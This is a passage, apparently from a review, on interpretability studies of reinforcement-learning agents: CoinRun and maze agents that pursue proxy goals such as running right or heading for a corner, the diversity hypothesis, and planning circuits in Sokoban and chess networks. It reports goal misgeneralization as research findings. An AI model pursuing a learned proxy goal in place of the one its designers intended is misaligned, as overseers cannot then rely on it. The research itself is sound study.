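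Even a real drop in attribution could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might give the same response less weight. Hilton suspected a mixture. In the first case, the claim that the feature detects coins fails when the coin is moved, while in the second, only the claim that coins raise the value estimate fails.

The last objection was that the examples used to name features show only the strongest responses, so a feature that gives coins a small weight may still have coins in most of its examples. Hilton mentioned a case from the original study, where a feature's examples all contained buzzsaws although it often responded to platforms without any. The objection weakens both the group's evidence that the new features mixed coins with other things and the original evidence that the coin feature detected only coins.

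The group's later experiments avoid most of these problems by using a network trained on the Procgen version and comparing images with and without a coin, which doesn't require choosing any features. But that network is different from the one Hilton explained. In Hilton's network, the effect of the missing squares, the attribution of features chosen in ordinary levels, and the division of responsibility between early and late layers remain untested.

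### The critic values the wall and the actor runs through it

These later experiments appeared in the 2022 version of the group's paper, which introduced its formal definition of goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and averaged the critic's value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

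Because an average can hide a small effect, the researchers also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the value estimate. In both ordinary and changed levels, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin occasionally stood out too, so they concluded only that the wall appears to matter more. They ignored whether each influence was positive or negative because the signs were hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value estimate.

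In the experiment with a wall the agent could pass through, the agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although one might expect the actor to head for the end wall and stay there if the critic assigns a high value to it. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the agent kept moving.

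This disagreement between the actor and the critic is possible because the critic guides the actor only during training, and afterwards the actor chooses actions without it. In ordinary levels the agent never gets past the end wall, so training could not correct a disagreement about what to do there. "Values the end wall" and "goes right" lead to the same behavior in every training level, just as "seeks coins" and "goes right" do.

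One network can therefore need separate explanations for its critic and its behavior, and the two can generalize to different extents. "Values the end wall" describes the critic fairly well but wrongly predicts the agent's behavior at a permeable wall, while "goes right" predicts the behavior but not the value estimates. Hilton's attributions to the value function explained the critic, so even if the coin had kept its positive attribution everywhere, concluding that the agent would go and get it would have required a further assumption. The two outputs of Hilton's network are more closely connected than those of the group's network because they come from the same final layer, but that layer can still weight a feature differently for the value and the choice of action.

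### Coins and walls at the end of every level

Hilton and colleagues came close to identifying the underlying problem before anyone moved the coin. They noticed that some attributions had an unexpected sign and suggested that the cause was collinearity, meaning that two things occur together so regularly that their effects are hard to separate. One of their examples was coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level.

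Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add *a* points for the coin and *b* points for the wall, as long as *a* + *b* = 2. It might add 1 for each or, in a case Hilton and colleagues also give, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could also add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. All of these give the same estimate in every training level, so training does not favor any of them. They give different estimates when the coin is alone in the middle of a level, where it would raise the estimate by 1, 3 or 0 points respectively.

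If the critic were a plain sum like this, attribution would reveal which division the network had learned, and the coin would have the same effect wherever it was. But in Hilton's network, the coin had positive attribution at the end of ordinary levels and mostly none in the changed ones. A likely reason, though Hilton's objections leave room for others, is that the feature depends on the coin's surroundings. Given the filter sizes, each unit in the third layer receives input from a patch about 24 pixels wide in a 64-pixel-wide image, which is easily enough to include a coin and the wall beside it. We can't tell from ordinary levels whether such a unit detects "a coin" or "a coin near the end wall", because the coin in those levels is always near the end wall.

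The attributions can thus accurately record what contributed to the value estimate in training levels without containing any information about the agent's goal. To learn about the goal, researchers had to test the agent in levels where the coin was away from the wall.

Agents in related games also respond to landmarks instead of rewards. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) trained agents on four Procgen games with an added module that sorts the network's internal states into eight groups. In Ninja, the agent jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right. The network entered the group associated with approaching the mushroom when the right-hand wall appeared, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode with the wall in view and no mushroom, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a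 long time, and the network stayed in that group throughout.

In Jumper, where a radar in the corner of the screen points to a carrot, the researchers erased the carrot from an image and the network assigned the image to the same group as before. Zhang and colleagues report that the results for CoinRun were similar to those for Ninja. These are single examples, and a group of internal states is only loosely tied to an action. Still, the explanation "relies on the end wall" doesn't apply to Jumper, where the radar is the cue, while the vaguer "relies on whatever accompanies the reward" fits both games.

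Training a network directly on the reward doesn't remove the dependence on context. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the reward for a single step of CoinRun from the images before and after it. Only 0.93% of steps earned a reward, and the end wall is often visible before the agent touches the coin, so the wall alone is a poor guide to the reward. The networks' predictions still appeared to be correct when the images were edited so that the platform continued past the coin, with no wall.

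Other edits did. Filan took 16 steps in which the agent reached the coin, for which the true reward is 10, and edited them by hand. Two networks trained for different lengths of time gave these average predictions:

| Images | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Agent and coin both shifted to the left | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the agent, which jumps up to it | 0.15 | 0.3 |

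A network that represented the distance between agent and coin, and used it properly, would have predicted all of these rewards correctly. Filan trained probes to read that distance from the activations, but even the best probe had about half the error of always guessing the average, on images where the coin was nearby and visible. The coin's new position may not fully explain the wrong predictions, because the game normally keeps the agent in the center of the screen and the edited images are odd in other ways too. But although these networks did well on ordinary test data, what they had learned about reaching a coin depended on how coin and agent are usually arranged.

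### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually learn features that people can understand at some level of abstraction, such as colors or objects, if and only if its training levels vary enough in that respect. Their reason for the "only if" is that a network trained on too little variety can score highly by memorizing its levels, without learning general features. They meant the "if" more loosely, since a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

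The researchers' observations in CoinRun fit this. The generator rearranges objects, and the layer with interpretable features was the one that locates objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorized particular color combinations. The game's rules are few and fixed, and the later layers contained mixtures that the researchers found hard to decipher.

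To test the idea, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then independently judged eight features of each network, looking at whether a feature kept focusing on the same kind of object and whether its attribution made sense. The table gives averages over the two networks, and for the features over both researchers as well:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
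|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All of these networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training success is again weak evidence of what a network has learned. For the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, which suggests that the network had memorized how long each level takes. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

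The trend is strong, but the measurement is rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They weren't told how many levels a network had seen, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which made finding one more likely. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. The results also don't establish that better generalization produces interpretable features, because the two don't always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on new levels grew by 11 percentage points while the share of interpretable features didn't grow.

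Another of their experiments gave the hypothesis less support. They tried to see what individual features respond to by generating images that activate them strongly, a method that works on networks trained on photographs. For CoinRun, it produced only clouds of color. Making the visuals more varied with randomly generated graphics and image noise made no noticeable difference. They suggested that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

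Later work provides only indirect evidence about the hypothesis. Filan trained the reward networks on 9,925 episodes of a game with generated levels. That is close to the number of levels at which Hilton and colleagues judged most features interpretable, but Filan still found no accurate representation of the distance to the coin. This is some evidence against the "if" half of the hypothesis. However, these networks had a different design and task, and testing for distance with a linear probe differs from judging whether a feature picks out coins.

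The hypothesis makes different predictions about the coin at different levels of abstraction. CoinRun varies which objects appear and how they are laid out, so the hypothesis predicts recognizable features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in ordinary levels, and Hilton and colleagues found them. But the coin's position relative to the end of the level never varied, so at that level of abstraction the hypothesis predicts no pressure to represent the coin separately from the end wall. This matches what the group found when it moved the coin. The second prediction is easy to make with hindsight, but without a precise definition of "level of abstraction" it is hard to say in advance which kinds of variety are needed for a feature to form. Hilton and colleagues themselves asked whether the term could be made precise.

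They also recognized that their measure of generalization depended on the choice of levels. They had tested networks on the full range of levels the CoinRun generator can produce, and noted that they would need levels from a wider class of games to show how little CoinRun's visual patterns and rules vary. Their interpretability ratings have the same limitation, because a feature could count as interpretable if it focused consistently on coins in ordinary levels, where every coin is in its usual place.

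Koch and colleagues trained agents with some randomly placed coins, and these agents miss far fewer coins. Studying them would test the diversity hypothesis more directly. If the hypothesis holds for coin positions, these agents should have a feature that responds to coins anywhere in the level, and removing it should make them run past coins again. The group reported only how the agents behaved, so it isn't known whether they have such a feature.

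## How far does the explanation of the maze agent's goals reach?

The maze game has a counterpart to the CoinRun agents that trained with some coins out of place. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents, each with the cheese in a top-right region of n×n squares, using a different n for each agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of the n = 5 agent's network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The researchers chose this agent because it misgeneralizes, so it isn't a random sample even of these 15.

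An agent that only went to the corner would have missed the cheese in many of its training mazes, because the region where the cheese appeared contains up to 25 squares. This network therefore had to learn something about the cheese, at least when it was near the corner. An explanation of the network's goals has to predict what the network does when the cheese is somewhere else.

### Cheese or corner

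In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out together and then separate at a point that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. "Goes to the corner" is therefore a poor explanation of this network, though "goes to the cheese" is also wrong in more than a quarter of these mazes.

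They then predicted the outcome from three distances, using the model

P(cheese) = σ(b₀ − b₁c − b₂s − b₃d)

where σ is again the logistic function, c is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, s is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d is the straight-line distance between those two. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ all came out positive, so the agent is less likely to go for cheese that is far from the corner or far from the decision square.

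The model predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly in mazes it was not fitted on. Always guessing "cheese" gives 71.4%, so using the three distances removes about 38% of the errors that guess makes. No explanation could reach 100%, because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, but it's unclear how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

Most of the improvement comes from c. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%, compared with 81.9% without s and 81.7% without d. Because s and d are strongly correlated (0.886), either can largely substitute for the other. Whether both have an effect matters because an agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would respond to the number of steps, not the straight-line distance through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it, however long the path.

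The evidence for an effect of d is weaker than for the effect of path length. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out d did not reduce accuracy. The researchers also tested path length directly. When they edited a maze to make the path to the cheese longer while keeping both straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, each active in certain contexts. The regression is better evidence that the agent's choices depend on context than that it has several goals, since an agent with a single goal can also make choices that depend on distance. The researchers suggested a candidate agent that values being near the corner at every step, gives the cheese a fixed value, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted it would predict well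 but had not tested it.

Two goals may also be too few to explain the agent's behavior. In some mazes, the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles in a dead end. The researchers first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but called that a mistake in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post that first reported the work.

Another possibility is that the agent passes through the corner on its way to the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this in a hand-made maze with one of the Langosco networks. They put the agent in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. The agent's probability of moving down was about 51%, and its probability of moving left, toward the cheese, was less than 10%. This counts against the explanation, but the result comes from only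 one maze.

Context-dependent goals are compatible with the orderly preferences that Brown and Young found in 108 of their maze agents, where a single score per object predicted most choices. They measured each preference as a share of 100 episodes in different mazes, which averages over distances. An agent could choose the red cross over the blue ring in most mazes and still go for whichever was closer in many of them. Their scores summarize what an agent tends to prefer across mazes and omit how its choice varies from one maze to the next, which the regression describes.

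### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. In channel 55, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves when the cheese moves. Mini and colleagues looked through all 128 channels and found 11 that track the cheese this way.

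They hypothesized that these 11 channels influence behavior only through the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze. If the hypothesis is exactly right, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, even if the walls differ. Activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should tend to make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other place.

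Across 200 mazes, resampling the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Resampling from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The difference is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position and that the network uses it. The 11% shows that they also carry other information that affects the action. Even if the hypothesis is true, we shouldn't expect the 40% to be near 100%. Cheese in a new place often calls for the same action, and the other 117 channels still hold activations from the original maze.

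A second test gave a weaker result. It used causal scrubbing, a method in which researchers randomize everything that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and check whether behavior stays the same. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over all the free squares of 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with 11 other channels picked at random:

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
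|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the cheese's position matters for the first set of channels and not for the second. The hypothesis also predicts that the top-left number is close to zero, but it is 70% of the number next to it. It is even higher than the corresponding number for the random channels, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

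The researchers give two reasons to be cautious about this result. They may have picked channels with unusually large effects on all behavior. Also, most squares in a maze are corridors, so an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few where the agent has a real choice. The second reason explains why all four numbers are small, but not why the two in the top row are so close.

Their search could also have missed channels. They looked for ones that visibly follow the cheese, but a network can spread information over many channels so that none shows it clearly. In the network's first layer, for example, Trim and Grayston found no single channel that picked out the cheese, but when they grouped positions in the image by their activations across all channels, some groups corresponded to the cheese. They tried the same grouping on the layer that contains channel 55 and couldn't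 clearly interpret the result. The unclear result is a limit of their method and doesn't count against the finding about channel 55, which Trim and Grayston didn't test.

### Redirecting the agent

If channel 55 marks where the cheese is, creating a mark somewhere else should send the agent there. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting a single activation in that channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. The researchers had tuned the +5.5 by hand on one maze, and it is about nine times the normal value of around 0.6.

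To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every free square in turn. For a square that is t steps from the start, they computed

P = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step along the shortest path. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These numbers are not success rates. An agent that took each correct step with a probability of 0.647 would walk a ten-step path without a single deviation only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after some detours.

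Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese through mechanisms they didn't find. Part of the gap could instead come from the edits themselves, since a single huge activation in an otherwise ordinary grid never occurred in training. Either way, an explanation based on the 11 channels predicts less of the agent's behavior than the cheese's position does.

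Even with the edits, the agent is less likely to reach targets farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. This was also true before the edits, which on average raised the probability at every distance. The effect of maze size is less clear. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, wrote in a 2023 post that the agent seemed harder to redirect in small mazes, but in the later measurements P fell as mazes got larger.

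### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The researchers had found channel 55 by following up a simpler intervention. They recorded the activations h of the same layer twice with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese in place and once without it, and took the difference:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

They then subtracted this cheese vector from the layer's activations at every step the agent took in that maze. At the starting square, the result is trivial because the subtraction leaves exactly the activations the network would have without cheese. At other squares, the mouse's new position changes the activations, so the same vector might not work, but it usually did. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of heading for the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made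 the agent's movements somewhat incoherent.

Whether v works in another maze seems to depend on where the cheese is. The vector from maze 0 worked in maze 795, which has different walls but has the cheese in the same place, and did nothing in maze 3. In the individual mazes that the researchers inspected, a vector often transferred if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This is evidence against v representing how much the agent wants cheese, because such a vector should work in any maze. Adding such a vector should also make the agent keener on cheese, but adding v had almost no effect.

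These results fit a different explanation, in which subtracting v hides the cheese at one location. Adding v would then do nothing because the network already detects the cheese there. In some mazes, subtracting v had the same effect on the agent as removing the cheese from the image. In at least one other maze the effects differed, so this explanation is also only approximate.

Turner computed a second vector from the difference in activations between a maze and a copy in which a new passage led up to the extreme top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent more strongly to the corner, including in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped in a dead end. Subtracting it did nothing, which Turner couldn't explain. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

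The top-right vector transferred more widely than the cheese vector, but its effect was not always the same. The vector from maze 0 sent the agent to the top-right corner in maze 2, but in maze 28 its effect was closer to "go up and then right". A vector from a very small maze drew the agent to the center of a large one. This may be because the image of a small maze is mostly padding, so its top-right corner is in a different part of the image than a large maze's. If so, the vector partly encodes a location in the image, as the cheese vector does.

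### The other networks

The results so far concern one network, but Mini and colleagues also fitted their regression to the networks with n from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. (The first two networks never went for cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.) In all 13 networks, the agent was less likely to go for the cheese if it was far from the corner or many steps from the decision square. They describe the signs of the coefficients as somewhat stable, and all the instability is in the straight-line distance from the decision square, which had the expected effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. That distance also added nothing in the second batch of runs, so the claim that visual closeness matters generalizes less well than the rest of the explanation.

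Before trying the cheese vector on the other networks, Turner recorded a prediction, with 80% confidence, that it would visibly work in at least 7 of the 14. Using a new vector for each network, it worked in all those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for n = 2 and less clean for n = 14. Turner judged this from plots of a few mazes, without measuring an effect size. The results support the general claim that subtracting a cheese vector makes these networks disregard the cheese, but they don't show that a vector from one network works in another.

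The same check showed that one of the original findings, that adding the cheese vector does nothing, did not hold in the network with n = 6. There, adding the vector made the agent seek the cheese more, at least in the maze where Turner tried it. The original finding had suggested that the network can't detect cheese more than it already does, but it may instead be a peculiarity of the network with n = 5.

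Mini and colleagues identified the 11 channels in that network only. Training assigns channel numbers arbitrarily, so the claim to test is that each network has some channels, whatever their numbers, that follow the cheese and redirect the agent when edited. The success of the cheese vector makes this plausible, because if subtracting a vector can hide the cheese from all these networks, each must represent it somehow.

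There is only one network for each region size, so a difference between two of them could come from the training levels or from the training seed. Mini also retrained networks of the same design, but reported only a general impression that they behaved similarly. All of these networks share one architecture and one learning algorithm. In an online discussion, a reader predicted that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would produce an agent that finds the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. One of the researchers would have been somewhat surprised by that, but thought there was a good chance that such an agent would also have channels that track the cheese and can redirect it. Training this agent would show whether the mixture of cheese and corner goals comes from the training levels or from the way these particular networks learned.

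### A belief about the cheese or a wish for it

The researchers first described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their post objected that the channel might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If so, editing it would redirect the agent by changing that belief, and the agent would still have the goal of reaching the cheese.

One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the agent to wherever the cheese seems to be, and that an input to this computation counts as part of it. Under that definition, the two descriptions are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about other agents. The reader argued that in an agent with more complicated plans, changing a belief would not have predictable effects on behavior, and the researcher agreed.

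The evidence fits the reader's description better. The resampling experiments tested whether the channels depend only on the cheese's position. If so, the channels look the same whether the agent pursues the cheese or ignores cheese in the same position because the path is long. The choice between cheese and corner must then depend on something outside these channels. Resampling from mazes with the cheese far from the corner also suggests this, because the agent often still went to the corner.

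A more decisive experiment would separate the position of the cheese from its value. Researchers could train an agent in mazes where the color of the walls shows whether the cheese will earn a reward or a penalty. If a channel encodes a belief about where the cheese is, it should respond to the cheese in both kinds of maze, and activating it artificially should attract the agent when the cheese is rewarded and repel it when the cheese is penalized. If the channel encodes a wish to reach the cheese, it should respond only when the cheese is rewarded, and activating it artificially should attract the agent in both kinds of maze. Briefly retraining the existing network with a penalty for cheese would take less compute, but it might change the channels themselves.

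Whether a channel only encodes the cheese's location or also makes the agent go there would affect how far the finding could generalize across tasks. In a game where cheese is poisonous, a channel that only encodes the location could still do so, but it would no longer be true that the channel makes the agent go to the cheese.

### Directions in the last convolutional layer

If the 11 channels mainly encode where the cheese is, the pull toward the corner must come from elsewhere in the network. Another researcher looked for its source in the last convolutional layer of the same network, starting with two mazes that differed by a single wall. The path to the cheese began with a step up in the first maze and a step to the right in the second. Channel 121 was far more active in the first maze. A similar channel, 73, was active when the path to the cheese led right.

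In mazes with the cheese in the training region, high activity in channel 121 almost always meant that the cheese was up. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95% of the cases where the channel was highly active at a decision square, but this usually led it away from the cheese. For channel 73, the figures at decision squares were:

| Position of the cheese | Right leads to the cheese, and the agent goes right | Right leads to the corner, and the agent goes right | Agent doesn't go right |
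|---|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 65% | 2% |

Both "active when the cheese is to the right" and "makes the agent go right" describe this channel well in training mazes, but only the second still fits well elsewhere. Explanations of the CoinRun agent have the same ambiguity, but here it concerns a single channel. Looking inside the network did not resolve it, so the researcher still had to move the cheese to tell the two descriptions apart.

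To test whether channel 121 affects the agent's behavior, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 15×15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. The agent starts in the bottom left and seldom needs to go up in these mazes, so weakening any tendency to go up would probably help. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the channel pushes the agent upward, but it doesn't show that the misgeneralization begins there. It could begin in any earlier layer that makes channel 121 respond to the route to the corner, and the researcher left the search for that layer to later work.

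## Do planning mechanisms found in game-playing networks work beyond the puzzles they were found on?

The 11 channels that track the cheese's location in the maze network don't explain how the network finds a route. Researchers have traced much of the route-finding in networks that play Sokoban, a harder puzzle. They describe a computation, such as extending a path one square at a time, that might work on boards unlike those in training.

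In Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The agent therefore has to work out several pushes in advance.

The main network in these studies is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its three layers run three times before each action and keep their state from one action to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square of the board. Training is model-free, which means the network gets no model of what its actions will do and no procedure for searching through possible actions.

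### Reading and editing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that a DRC agent stores its plan square by square. For each square, the agent would represent the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as the value if it won't do so. They trained probes to predict these values from only the 32 activations at a single square. These probes predicted both values far better than probes that read the board itself, and adding the activations of neighboring squares barely helped.

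Probes for the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, although they had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes. This suggests that the network did not store a list of upcoming actions, such as left, left, up.

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector for the desired arrow to the activations at a square. For each kind of arrow, they built 200 levels with a short route and a long one, erased the short route from the plan and added an arrow toward the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

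| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Those levels were simple and handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC network and edited its plans on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing a box's arrow changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted the edit as successful if any worked.

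Editing the agent's arrows succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count, but these edits worked best in the handmade levels. The two results may be compatible, because the agent's arrows seem to matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the arrows were tested in the handmade levels while the agent was walking toward the boxes.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same network again and found that they could read its plan without probes, because individual channels already represent the planned moves. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the network will push a box right from there. They classified 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as path channels, which represent planned moves of the boxes, the agent or both.

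Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Edits to the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than edits based on the earlier probe did.

The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

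1. Kernels that read the board activate arrows next to the boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels copy an arrow's activation to the next square. Some work forward from a box and others backward from a target. Weaker kernels turn corners, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path.
4. The extension kernels also copy negative activations back along a blocked path. This weakens the path and lets an alternative replace it.
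5. If arrows in different directions compete at a square, the strongest suppresses the others.

To test the fourth step, the researchers made the negative activations at obstacles positive. In one level, the network then planned a path through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change kept the neighboring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in short-term channels, which represent moves within about ten steps. The rate is probably lower in short-term channels because their negative activations also help choose between paths.

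The explanation doesn't cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Sometimes a small, seemingly irrelevant change to an obstacle also changes which plan the network picks.

### Larger boards

All training levels were 10×10 squares, including the outer wall. The layers that hold the plan can run on a board of any size, but the last stage of the network, which turns the plan into an action, only accepts 10×10. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with a much simpler one trained to imitate it. The replacement chose the same action 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. They then tried the network on levels that people had designed for human players:

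| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The planning layers work on some larger boards without retraining. How much performance they lose because of size is unclear, since the larger levels may also be harder in other ways. In one easy collection, the network solved 14 of the 19 levels that were larger in both dimensions, while in another it solved none of 50 levels, regardless of size. The imperfect replacement stage may also have caused some failures.

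Zigzag levels separate the effects of size and difficulty better, because the route is obvious and only gets longer as the board grows. The network solved them up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, however much extra computation it got before moving.

The later paper traces this failure to the path channels, where activations fade as a path gets longer. As a simplified example, suppose each step keeps 80% of the activation. After 10 squares, about 11% is left, which may be enough on a training board. After 30 squares, only 0.1% is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share kept per step to 96%, which leaves 29% after 30 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows with every step and may no longer fade when it should.

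The actual network behaved much like this. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update its state by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of another level that it had previously solved only at 20×20. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, which the paper elsewhere gives as the factor that works, the plan on a 40×40 board got stuck in a loop.

This repair is good evidence that fading activations cause the failure, but weaker evidence that the extension kernels are responsible. The repair multiplies many other weights too, and multiplying only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The researchers report the repair for only two level designs, so it isn't clear how many of the human-made levels it would help with.

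### Other networks and another game

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in all four additional training runs of the same architecture, and the competition between directions in most of them. The mechanism evidently doesn't depend on one training seed, although the automatic labeling method they used agreed only moderately with their hand labels on the original network.

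Bush and colleagues tested the arrows, though not the kernels, in other designs. One DRC network had a single layer that ran nine times per action, and another had nine layers that ran once. A third network, a ResNet, had no memory, so it had to form its plan from scratch at every step. Probes detected both kinds of arrow in all three, and editing the arrows changed the agent's route.

The most effective layer to edit sometimes differed from the layer where the probes were most accurate. In the nine-layer network, edits to the box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes did slightly better at layer 8. All these networks store their plans as arrows on squares, but researchers have to find which layers control the agent separately for each network. The networks are also all convolutional, and nobody has reverse-engineered the planning algorithm in a Sokoban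 network other than the DRC.

The only other game was Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on it and found little sign of the arrows that show how the agent will next enter each square. After trying other concepts, they could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The plans also looked different, in that they often led to a nearby target, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible, and large parts of them kept changing.

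The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they used only probes, without any edits. They chose the 16-step version after the original had failed, so it still needs a test on another game or network. DRC networks may represent where the agent is going in both games, but the specific account of how they do so in Sokoban did not hold in the other game.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

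Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the policy network alone, which picks a move from the current position without external search. The network is a 15-layer Transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

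The researchers didn't expect the network to look ahead in every position, so from 900,000 puzzles they selected about 22,500 that it solved but a smaller version of Leela did not. In each puzzle, the best line of play is at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, the square a piece moves to on the third move should influence its choice of first move.

They tested this by replacing the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing them on the most influential other square, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average. A probe could also predict the third move with 92%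 accuracy.

The selection favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. These made up 47% of the puzzles before filtering and 83% after. The results were weaker in the other puzzles, so the evidence for look-ahead is strongest for sacrifices. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

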